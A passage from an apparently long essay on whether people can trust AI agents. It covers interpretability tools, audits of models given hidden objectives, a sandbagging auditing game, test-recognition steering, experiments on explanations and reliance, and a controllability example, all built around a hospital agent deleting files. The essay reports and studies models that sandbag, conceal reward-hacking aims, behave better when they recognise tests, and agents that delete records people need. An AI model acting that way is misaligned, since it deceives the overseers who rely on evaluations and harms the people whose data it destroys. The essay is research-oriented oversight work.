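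Silence is more informative when misconduct would have to be repeated. If an agent revealed each bad deletion independently 25% of the time, it would have only about a 0.3% chance of making 20 of them without revealing any. Even a modest disclosure rate would therefore probably expose an agent that regularly deleted files it knew people needed. The calculation fails if the agent always leaves out the same kind of reason, because the disclosures are then not independent. Disclosure at this rate also offers little protection against a single disastrous act. If the agent deleted the only copy of the patients' records, there would be a 75% chance that its text gave no warning.

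## What looking inside a model shows

Even when an agent deletes a file without writing down a reason, its developer can record every number in the calculation that produced the command. The developer can also read every weight in the model. These are the billions of numbers, set by training and then fixed, that turn each layer's activations into the next layer's. But nobody can tell by looking at the weights whether the agent will spare a hospital's only copy of a file.

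Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, discuss two sources of this opacity. A network contains too many numbers for anyone to hold in mind, and those numbers don't stand for anything on their own. In an engineer's model of a bridge, a number might be the load on a cable, but a network's weight of 0.37 is only the value that happened to improve its results in training. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei quotes his colleague Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

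A complete description of the network would be perfectly faithful but as hard to understand as the network itself. Any explanation people can understand has to leave something out. Researchers have three main ways of producing such explanations.

### Probes

Suppose an engineer has a thousand storage volumes and knows which are the only copies of their contents. To train a linear probe, she has the agent read about each volume and records the activations *a*₁ to *a*ₙ at one layer. A computer then chooses multipliers *w*₁ to *w*ₙ and a constant *b* so that the score

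*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

is positive for only copies and negative for the rest. If the score is also right for volumes she kept out of the training, the activations carry information that separates the two groups.

This result shows less than it seems to. If the only copies in her sample were mostly old, the probe may have learned to detect age. Even a perfect probe for only copies wouldn't show that the agent uses the information, which could be present in the model without affecting what the agent does.

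The labels can also be a problem. The engineer can check "only copy" against an inventory, but a deception probe needs examples of deception. Developers have few confirmed examples from real work, so they rely heavily on staged ones.

Probes are still popular because they take little compute. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert" to them, and called them simple, boring and effective.

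### Features

A probe can detect only what researchers thought to look for. To learn what else a model represents, they have to break its activations into parts without choosing the parts in advance. Individual neurons, the units that each produce one number inside a layer, are poorly suited to be these parts because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things (Anthropic, 2023). For example, one neuron in the image-recognition model Inception v1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

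The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Two neurons are enough for three concepts:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Contract | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 reacts to all three concepts, so someone who looks only at that neuron can't tell a car from a contract. Together, the readings from both neurons identify the concept, as long as the concepts rarely occur at the same time.

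A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to untangle such mixtures. It learns a long list of directions *d*₁, *d*₂, …, called features, and rewrites each set of activations as a sum *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …. Training penalises both errors in the sum and large total strengths *f*, so nearly all the strengths are zero. A person or another AI model labels each feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

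If a feature labelled "irreplaceable record" is active while the agent reads about a volume, the model is probably representing something like that concept. But the label may fit the examples that activate the feature most strongly and be wrong for others. The sum of the features also never reproduces the model's activations exactly, and whatever the hospital is worried about could be in the part the features miss.

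### Interventions

Engineers can also change an activation partway through a calculation and see how the output changes. When Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers have also traced how features activate one another. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which together with "capital" leads to "Austin". If suppressing "Texas" changed the answer, that would be evidence that the model works out the answer in steps and hasn't just memorised it.

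Probes and features show what information a model contains, and interventions test whether the model uses it. If the engineer suppresses "irreplaceable record" and the agent starts deleting such volumes when it had been keeping them, she has good evidence that the feature was helping to protect them in those runs. Turning a feature up gives weaker evidence about how the model ordinarily behaves, because it can push activations beyond their normal range. For example, turning up the bridge feature showed that it could make Claude fixate on the bridge, which Claude didn't ordinarily do.

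### Audits with a known answer

Nobody knows the right explanation for an ordinary model's behavior, so researchers can't check whether these methods find it. To test the methods, they plant a fault in a model and ask other people to look for it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking and conceal that aim, then gave the model to four teams who didn't know what the aim was. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Amodei, describing an experiment of this kind at Anthropic, says some teams made productive use of interpretability tools. Auditors can therefore find a concealed aim, but one model and four teams are too few to show how much the tools contributed. The experiment also lacked a comparison model with no hidden aim, so it couldn't show whether the teams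 would have raised false alarms.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game to which UK AISI added models that weren't sandbagging. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged by underperforming on some tests unless they received a password. The other three were harmless, but two of them had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging, and could read transcripts, vary the prompts and use deception probes.

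The blue team correctly classified one of the five models. It estimated a more than 90% chance that each harmless model was sandbagging, and the only model it recommended deploying was a sandbagger. The probes had correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model on many tasks, and the team would have done somewhat better by relying on them. But the double negatives also triggered the probes, and the team found the readings too hard to interpret and check.

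In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test restored the full ability of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved harmless models too. The team ran out of time to try it on every model and got two out of five right, slightly worse than guessing. A single blue team and a handful of models can't establish how often evaluators would fail in practice, but the game suggests that a developer can remove sandbagging without being able to tell whether it was there.

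AuditBench is much larger. Sheshadri and colleagues gave 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most versions it also had one extra tool:

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
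|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| The model continues answers that someone else began | 51.6% |
| Activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work entirely from outside the model, each using a second AI model to write a wide range of prompts. Steering towards honesty hurt the audits, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on them. Other tools that use activations helped with some models. On the easiest group to audit, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

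Features did help to expose one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 audits with plain chat, in 8 when a sparse autoencoder was added, and in 15 with each of two outside tools. Another model's hidden fault was faking solutions to impossible programming problems. The features pointed to the format of programming contests, but the agent missed the connection and kept asking general questions about puzzles. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model might have done better.

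An audit's success also depends on what the model writes. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with planted biases in clinical decisions. Auditors found racial bias most often and age bias least often. When they worked only from outside the model, their success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the model's chain of thought openly used the bias.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, separated the two by controlling how each model explained itself. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as saying yes if logging is off and the risk score is above 70. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation at all. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. Its average accuracy was as follows:

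| Evidence | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten decisions and the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Ten decisions and the best gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Ten decisions and autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

A true explanation was more useful than any internal tool. Without one, only gradient methods helped. They estimate how much the model's answer would change if one part of its input changed slightly, so they track how the model uses the information. The features mostly failed to show whether a piece of information affected the decision.

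Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what an internal tool can add. Let *I* be the information, in natural-logarithm units, that the tool's output gives about the model's next answer beyond what the auditor already knows from the model's decisions and explanation. The tool can raise the best achievable accuracy in predicting that answer by at most √(*I*/2), so a tool that only repeats what the auditor could have learned by asking adds nothing. If *I* is 0.02, the gain can't exceed 10 percentage points.

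Planted faults may be unusually easy to find. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied faults that nobody had planted. In one case, a line of code produced random numbers from 2 to 11, but the model Gemma said the range was 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two quantities in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the names had caused it.

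Karvonen and colleagues then asked an AI agent to predict which changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. They gave it sparse autoencoders and two tools that describe activations in ordinary language, but none of them improved its predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but the one language tool the researchers checked explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. A planted fault often appears in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation, but here the word "max" was already in the code, so it didn't stand out. The study tested only tools that read activations. Changing the activations might have worked better, but that would have been close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict.

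### Amodei and Nanda

Amodei's case for looking inside models starts with the difficulty of detecting deception. He compares testing for it to asking people whether they are terrorists, which can be informative but is clearly unreliable. A model's internal calculations should be harder to fake than its words. Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers could repeat the scan after trying to fix those tendencies. In 2025 he was willing to bet strongly that such a scan would exist within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

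Nanda replied in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025). He had once agreed with the argument, but now thought its proponents held the two kinds of evidence to different standards. They saw the flaws in behavioural tests but overlooked equally serious flaws in interpretability, whose best tools make errors even when a model isn't hiding anything. Nanda doubts that either approach can provide highly reliable safeguards against an AI far more intelligent than people, though he says he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. He recommends combining several imperfect methods.

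Combining methods works best when they fail in different cases. If behavioural tests miss 20% of bad models and a probe independently misses half, together they miss 10%. If the probe catches only models that the tests already catch, the combination still misses 20%. An internal method can therefore be worth adding even if it is less accurate than behavioural tests, provided it catches some of the models they miss.

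So far, the 2026 audits support Nanda. Methods that work from outside the model found more planted faults than those that look inside it, and reading a model's features seldom helped anyone predict its behaviour. Nanda's team had already given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely, in favour of work it could test against practical goals (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

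But Amodei's argument is mainly about models whose words are misleading, and most test models have had little training to sound trustworthy. A commenter on Nanda's essay points out that companies put far more effort into making their products sound friendly. A commercial model's words may therefore be less reliable, relative to its internal calculations, than a test model's. The nearest match is the group of models in Pando with false explanations. For these models, the auditor was 5.6 percentage points more accurate with the best gradient method than with the model's own explanation.

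### Are single neurons readable after all?

Superposition was one of Nanda's reasons for pessimism. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had himself been pessimistic, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for it. He now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review report. Almost none of the neurons in Inception v1's last layer had been easy to interpret, but Cammarata found that at least 99% were with later design improvements and no change in the model's size or training data.

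Other research supports parts of this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a language model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, concludes that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active.

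Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron adds the word "John" both for questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for questions about the Bible, where John is the author of the fourth Gospel. The pairing seems arbitrary if one looks only at what activates the neuron. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

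If these findings hold up, engineers may be able to study a network's neurons directly instead of using a sparse autoencoder, which always leaves some of the activations unexplained. Because the full set of neurons leaves nothing out, this would remove one source of error that Nanda worried about.

Researchers would still have a great deal to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each piece of text to keep its predictions nearly as good. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. *Media Monitor* also reports two sceptical reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than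 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main role, if positive and negative activations count separately. But the minor roles matter too, because the hospital is worried about something the agent might do very rarely. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that mostly deals with Colorado but has a rare second role involving tornadoes. Even an engineer who knew every neuron's role might not know what behavior they produce together.

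### Finding a bad aim and ruling one out

An engineer can show that an agent has a bad aim with one convincing discovery, even if she doesn't understand the rest of the model. For example, she might find a mechanism that makes the agent put a lower bill ahead of keeping unique records, and then show that suppressing it stops the agent from deleting them. But to show that the agent has no bad aim, she has to know that nothing in the rest of the model amounts to one. A comment on Nanda's essay quotes him asking whether she would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model.

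Amodei's figures of thirty million features out of a billion concepts come to 3%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent has a bad aim, that the aim depends on one concept, and that the engineer has a 3% chance of having found that concept. If she examines all her features and finds nothing wrong, the chance of a bad aim falls only to 9.7%. If the aim instead involves a hundred concepts, any one of which would reveal it, and she has an independent 3% chance of having found each, the chance of a bad aim falls to about 0.5%. A complicated bad aim is therefore much easier to rule out than a simple one.

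This assumes that she would recognise a bad aim if she saw it. Both cost-cutting agents presumably have features for storage prices and for how often people open a file. The dangerous one differs because it lacks any concern for records that nobody uses, and a search for suspicious features won't find a missing concern.

Activations show only what a model computes on the inputs someone has tried, so examining them could miss a dormant aim, just as testing can. The weights encode everything the model can do, including any planted flaw that no black-box test would find, but they are much harder to interpret than activations.

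One commenter on Nanda's essay suggests that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the 0.1% where a bad aim might be hiding. Other commenters reply that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of the small parts of models they cover. Parts that make sense individually might also combine in unexpected ways. If an AI had to interpret the model because no person could, the hospital would need a reason to trust that AI.

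For now, looking inside an agent can give the hospital good reason to reject it, but a search that finds nothing is only modestly reassuring.

### Checking whether a model recognises a test

Internal evidence may be more useful for a narrower purpose, which is finding out how often an agent recognises tests.

Researchers can look for this recognition by recording a model's activations on two sets of prompts, one that looks like tests and one that looks like real use. They subtract the average activations for real use from the average for tests to get a direction. Activations that lie far along this direction suggest that the model has recognised a test, and subtracting the direction from the activations may suppress the recognition. Apollo Research reports that some kinds of misbehaviour increased when Anthropic inhibited such directions in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Nanda's talk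 cites similar work on a Claude Sonnet model, in which simple steering worked better than complicated methods.

The increase suggests that some of the models' good behaviour depended on recognising the tests. But the direction might also represent something else that differs between the two sets of prompts, such as general caution, and suppressing caution could cause misbehaviour by itself. Changing the activations by the same amount in random directions would help show whether the effect was specific to this direction. Karvonen and colleagues add that nobody can check whether unspoken recognition of a test caused a particular action, and that the tools' failure on questions that can be checked is a bad sign for such cases.

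Even partly suppressing an agent's recognition of tests could make them much more informative. In the earlier example of 50 clean tests, if steering reduced a bad agent's chance of recognizing each test from 99% to 90% without changing its other tendencies, the hospital's remaining suspicion would fall from 6.3% to 0.06%.

### Access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can't do any of this through an ordinary chat window. In their joint proposal, Apollo Research and AVERI argue that outside evaluators should have the same access as a developer's own staff, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. This would include the full chain of thought, the model's activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and permission to train the model further. If the developer can suppress a model's recognition of tests, outsiders should be able to do so too, because they would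 otherwise have to accept the developer's word about the most important tests. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act already says that adequate access for a developer's own evaluators includes activations and gradients where appropriate.

The audits support some of these requests more than others. Further training was the most effective method in the sandbagging game, and gradients were the only internal evidence that reliably helped in Pando. The case for access to activations is stronger if evaluators can intervene as well as read features.

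Giving evaluators deeper access to a model could expose trade secrets or help someone steal the model. Apollo Research and AVERI think evaluators could work in isolated, protected environments, which developers would have to start building now. The assessors already embedded at OpenAI and Anthropic could be the first to use these environments, if their agreements allow it.

Evaluators with this access would still have to convince other people of what they found. In the sandbagging game, even the blue team didn't trust its own probes when they were right. A hospital told only that a probe gave a high reading would find it even harder to judge what that meant. It would much more easily understand a report that the agent deleted a practice set of patients' records after evaluators suppressed its recognition that it was being tested.

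## Whether people judge better when they are shown more

Explanations often change how people feel about a computer system, but they improve people's decisions much less reliably. Researchers have studied this since about 2016, mostly by giving people a system's advice with or without an explanation. The hospital's managers may therefore not judge an agent better, even when they are shown evidence that is true and easy to follow.

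### Saying you trust a system and relying on it well

Studies often confuse how much people say they trust a system with calibrated reliance, which means following the system when, and only when, it is right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured calibrated reliance. They warn that trust scores are a poor guide to it. People may have to rely on a system they distrust, or may trust one mainly because it tends to agree with them.

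Suppose the hospital's agent must ask an engineer before it deletes anything. It proposes 100 deletions, of which 80 are safe and 20 would destroy something the hospital needs. These invented numbers show what might happen if the agent began to explain its proposals:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Safe deletions approved (of 80) | 64 | 70 |
| Harmful deletions approved (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
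| All deletions approved | 72 | 84 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 76 |

The engineer approves more proposals and would probably say that she trusts the agent more. She makes as many mistakes as before, but they are worse, because the hospital saves the cost of storing six useless files and loses six more that it needed. She has also become worse at telling safe deletions from harmful ones. Her approval rate rose from 80% to 87.5% for safe deletions and from 40% to 70% for harmful ones.

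If the agent were more accurate, so that 95 of the 100 deletions were safe, the same approval rates would give her 79 correct decisions without explanations and about 85 with them. She would get 95 by approving everything. Explanations that only make people more compliant can therefore look helpful when the system being tested is nearly always right.

In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people decide before they see the advice and again afterwards. Suppose the engineer starts out wrong in 20 cases where the agent is right, and changes her mind in 12 of them. She starts out right in 10 cases where the agent is wrong, and keeps her answer in 4. She has accepted good advice 60% of the time and resisted bad advice 40% of the time. Cases in which she agreed with the agent from the start are excluded because they don't show whether the advice influenced her.

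A trust score can hide whether people judge better. In Sunny's *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), 15 people used two loan-approval models, one about 90% accurate and the other deliberately degraded to about 65%. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations and 4.22 with explanations that people could question. Participants also accepted the degraded model more readily if they could follow or challenge its reasoning. Fifteen people are far too few to establish an effect, but higher trust in a model that is wrong about a third of the time would be bad for loan applicants.

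### Pricing flats with a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some people saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only the price it produced. The formula used either two or eight facts about the flat, but both versions gave the same price for nearly every flat, so any difference in people's estimates had to come from how the model was presented.

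In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. They also reported slightly more confidence in their model than people given the hidden eight-fact version did. But they did not follow it any more closely on ordinary flats, where doing so would have made them more accurate.

The researchers then showed everyone a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high, because it added the full amount for every bathroom and did not account for the shortage of bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not, even though the formula contained the mistake. A second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

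The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd flat, and their other two experiments fit this explanation. When people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, those who saw the formula did no worse than the rest. The difference also essentially disappeared when a notice pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Such a notice is also a kind of transparency, because it shows people the relevant fact. An engineer reviewing deletions might likewise gain more from the words "no other copy found" than from a page of the agent's reasoning.

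### Persuasive explanations

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that earlier studies that favoured explanations used systems much more accurate than the people they advised. In one, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the system 87%, and the two together 75%. Explanations brought people closer to the system's score, but the system was more accurate working alone.

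Bansal and colleagues therefore used systems about as accurate as people. They asked 1,626 participants to judge whether beer or book reviews were favourable, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants worked alone. Others saw the system's answer and its confidence level, and some of these also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the answer, and for the logic questions it was a short written argument.

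On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. Together they were right 89% of the time, so each corrected some of the other's mistakes. When the system also explained its answer, accuracy was 88%, which was not a significant change. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was right, much as in the engineer's table, so they raised accuracy when the system was right and lowered it when the system was wrong.

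The logic questions showed the same pattern, but the book reviews did not. For the reviews, explaining the system's answer improved people's accuracy by about 5% when the system was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned from such obvious errors to rely on the system less.

The researchers also tried giving people reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the system was unsure. People agreed with the system less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Explanations written by a human expert made no significant difference either.

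### How much information is too much?

Extra detail can also lower trust. Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) studied 103 learners on an online course who graded one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades to allow for harsh and lenient graders. One group saw only their final grade, another also read a short description of the adjustment, and a third saw the description along with the original grades and how the algorithm had changed them.

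The amount of information affected trust only among learners whose grade was clearly lower than the one they had given themselves. On a scale from 0 to 6, their average trust was 3.02 with the grade alone, 3.72 with the description added, and 2.77 with both the description and the original grades added. Kizilcec suggests that the description made the procedure seem fair, while the original grades either confused people or drew their attention back to the disappointing result.

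These groups were small, and Kizilcec measured only trust. A learner might be reassured to read in the description that the system corrected for "bias and accuracy" with an "expectation maximization algorithm", without knowing whether the algorithm worked. A learner who lost trust after seeing the original grades might have noticed a real problem. We would need to know which grades were wrong to tell which group judged better.

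Later reviews are also mixed. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. The square of that correlation is 0.04, so explainability statistically accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the analysis mainly covers systems other than today's language models.

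Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies in which an intervention, such as an explanation, improved people's reliance on AI, five in which it made reliance worse and six with no clear effect. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), which tested a chat assistant that explains a system's advice, reports that explanations were associated with higher trust and more over-reliance. People felt they understood the system better and found the explanations useful, which partly explained why they followed its advice when they should not have.

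### Explanations that mislead

Unlike the explanations discussed so far, those in *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) were designed to mislead. The researchers asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students most objected to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider previous time in jail and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two facts.

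They also wrote three sets of simple rules to serve as explanations of the model. Each gave the same answer as the model in at least 97% of cases. In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the model itself or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the students saw | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
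| Rules using race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 10% |
| Rules using none of those four facts | 70% |
| Rules using jail and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the difference between 9% and 88% is very large. The researchers had even warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

A misleading explanation can match a model's decisions because facts about people are often correlated. Suppose that all the defendants of one race in a city live in one postcode, and nobody else does. A rule about postcode then gives exactly the same answers as a rule about race. If the model uses race, an explanation that cites only postcode matches it perfectly but hides the use of race, which the students most wanted to know about. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can mislead in this way even if it agrees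 with the model in every case.

Vredenburgh's proposal relies on simpler models of this kind, so an institution could meet it with a false account of its rules, perhaps by accident. Schuster and Boge note that several methods of explanation may all give the same wrong explanation, so comparing them is of limited help. They would also require each method to explain closely related cases consistently before anyone relies on its agreement with the others.

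Letting people ask their own questions may be a better safeguard. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six more students a tool that let them explore the model and see, for instance, how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six would have deployed the model. The sample is tiny, but these students weren't limited to facts someone else had chosen to show them.

### Honesty about using AI

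A hospital may also have to decide whether to tell its patients that an AI agent manages their records. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, which found that people who disclose their use of AI are trusted less than people who do not. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that, in these experiments, students trusted a professor 16% less on learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

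Softer wording, such as saying a person had reviewed the AI's work, did not prevent the drop in trust. Familiarity with AI may reduce the drop but did not remove it. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), 261 people rated an author as less trustworthy, caring and competent after learning AI had written the text, but those who knew more about AI were more tolerant.

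Schilke and Reimann's follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, traces the loss of trust to three impressions: that the work is not done in the normal way, that the person is less committed to it, and that it is less authentically theirs. None of these is strong evidence that the work is bad. An AI's grades could be produced in an unusual way, with little effort from the professor, and still be more accurate than the professor's own. If they were less accurate, the students would be right to lower their trust, and disclosure would have served its purpose. The experiments don't establish whether the drop in trust is justified.

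They also show why people might keep quiet about using AI. Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed it. Suppose a designer loses 16 points of trust by disclosing and 30 by being exposed. The designer then loses less trust on average by staying silent if the chance of exposure is below 16/30, or about 53%. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), an article by the two researchers, suggests that a strictly enforced duty to disclose could change this calculation. It adds that the penalty may fade as AI becomes more common.

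### What builders of agents want to show

In most of these experiments, people saw one piece of advice at a time. An agent can take hundreds of steps, and several agents working together also exchange messages, so somebody has to choose what to display. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who had built such systems.

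The builders' answers depended on whom they had in mind. One builder wanted to know at every moment what an agent knew, because bad information could corrupt its decisions. Another thought ordinary users mainly needed a clear account of how the system works and what its strengths and weaknesses are. A third pointed out that companies list what a product can do but very rarely what it can't. Builders concerned with compliance wanted to be able to trace an answer back through the data and steps that led to it.

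Naik and colleagues conclude that these needs can conflict. The detail that helps a developer find a fault may overwhelm a user, and a summary written for users may leave out what an auditor needs. They interpreted 13 interviews rather than measuring an effect, but their conclusion fits what happened when people saw the pricing formula. The hospital could keep one complete record and show the engineer, the managers and the auditor different parts of it.

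Customers and developers may also think about transparency too late. The "catch-22" of the title is one builder's view that transparency matters for long-term trust, but customers first want proof that a system works and ask for transparency only later. Another builder said developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. The hospital may then need a log that nobody kept.

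### Explanations worth checking

There is a good argument that explanations help when checking them takes less effort than redoing the task. *Engaging with AI* (2025) cites a 2023 paper titled *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*. On this view, people often accept bad advice because checking it takes too much effort, so a useful explanation has to reduce that effort.

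Suppose the engineer has two hours to review 100 proposed deletions, and investigating one from scratch takes 20 minutes, so she can investigate six. If the agent writes "this volume is no longer needed", she can still investigate only six, and may accept the claim about the others without checking. If it writes "an identical copy is in the second data centre" and gives the location, she can compare the two copies in a minute and check all 100.

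Some of the disappointing results may have occurred because the explanations didn't make the AI's answers much easier to check. Highlighted words in a beer review don't prove that the review is favourable, so anyone who wants to be sure still has to read it, which took people about 17 seconds. The highlights gave them a reason to agree with the AI but saved them little work. A mathematical proof saves far more, because a program can check in moments a proof that may have taken years to find.

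A checkable explanation can be useful without being faithful. If the second copy of the hospital's data exists, the data is safe whatever made the agent propose the deletion. The engineer can rely on that deletion without trusting the agent, as the mathematician relies on a checked proof. But she has learned about only one decision, and very little about the agent's aims. She would learn more about its future conduct from an explanation of those aims, but that would be much harder to check.

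These experiments count against the claim that showing people more produces warranted trust. The law students' trust fails Jacovi and colleagues' causal test, since they all judged the same bail model and the rise from 9% to 88% came entirely from what they saw. The experiments don't refute the argument from missing assurances, which doesn't depend on transparency being sufficient. Its supporters can also point out that 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review tested novices, whose performance is a poor guide to what an expert auditor could do with several weeks and full access to a model.

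London's demand for trials applies to explanations as much as to diagnoses. Before the hospital relies on its engineer to catch the agent's mistakes, it could back up some files and slip deletions it knows are harmful into her queue. It could then count how many harmful and how many safe deletions she approves with and without the agent's explanations.

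## The gap between observing behaviour and acting on it

An engineer who correctly judges that a deletion would be harmful still has to be able to stop it. Around 1960, the engineer Rudolf Kalman gave separate mathematical definitions for knowing what a system is doing and being able to change it. A system is observable if someone who knows its inputs can work out its internal state from a finite series of outputs. It is controllable if a finite series of inputs can take it from any state to any other.

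Observability doesn't require measuring everything, since two readings of a car's position a minute apart give its average speed. But someone who can measure everything may still be unable to steer. Suppose an agent has introduced an error into some of the hospital's records, and other systems keep copying it into more of them. The engineer's dashboard shows the number of servers running, *s*, and the number of faulty records in thousands, *c*. Half the servers finish their work and shut down each hour, and she decides how many, *u*, to start. An hour later the numbers are:

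next *s* = 0.5 × *s* + *u*

next *c* = 1.2 × *c*

The system is observable because both numbers are on the screen, but *u* appears only in the equation for servers. Kalman's test for a system with two quantities is to follow one unit of input for two steps. Here, starting one server raises *s* by 1 after one hour and by 0.5 after two, and adds nothing to *c* either time. This proves that no series of inputs will ever affect *c*, the number of faulty records in thousands. Since *c* grows by 20% an hour, the engineer watches 1,000 faulty records become about 6,200 in ten hours and can't correct any of them.

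She needs another control, because a better dashboard wouldn't help her. The control has to be strong enough for the size of the problem when she starts using it. Suppose she gets a tool that repairs up to 500 records an hour. The error spreads to 20% more records each hour, so she can reduce the number of faulty records only while it is below 2,500. If she starts after five hours, when there are 2,488, the number slowly falls, but if she starts after six, when there are 2,986, it keeps rising however long she works.

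### From record to remedy

Several things have to go right before a record of harmful behaviour leads to a remedy. Software has to log the action. Someone then has to notice the entry, understand it, decide to intervene, get permission and act in time. Suppose the log is complete, and each later step has the following chance of success if the steps before it succeeded:

| Step | Chance of success | Chance of getting this far |
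|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.95 | 95% |
| Understand | 0.9 | 86% |
| Decide | 0.8 | 68% |
| Get permission | 0.8 | 55% |
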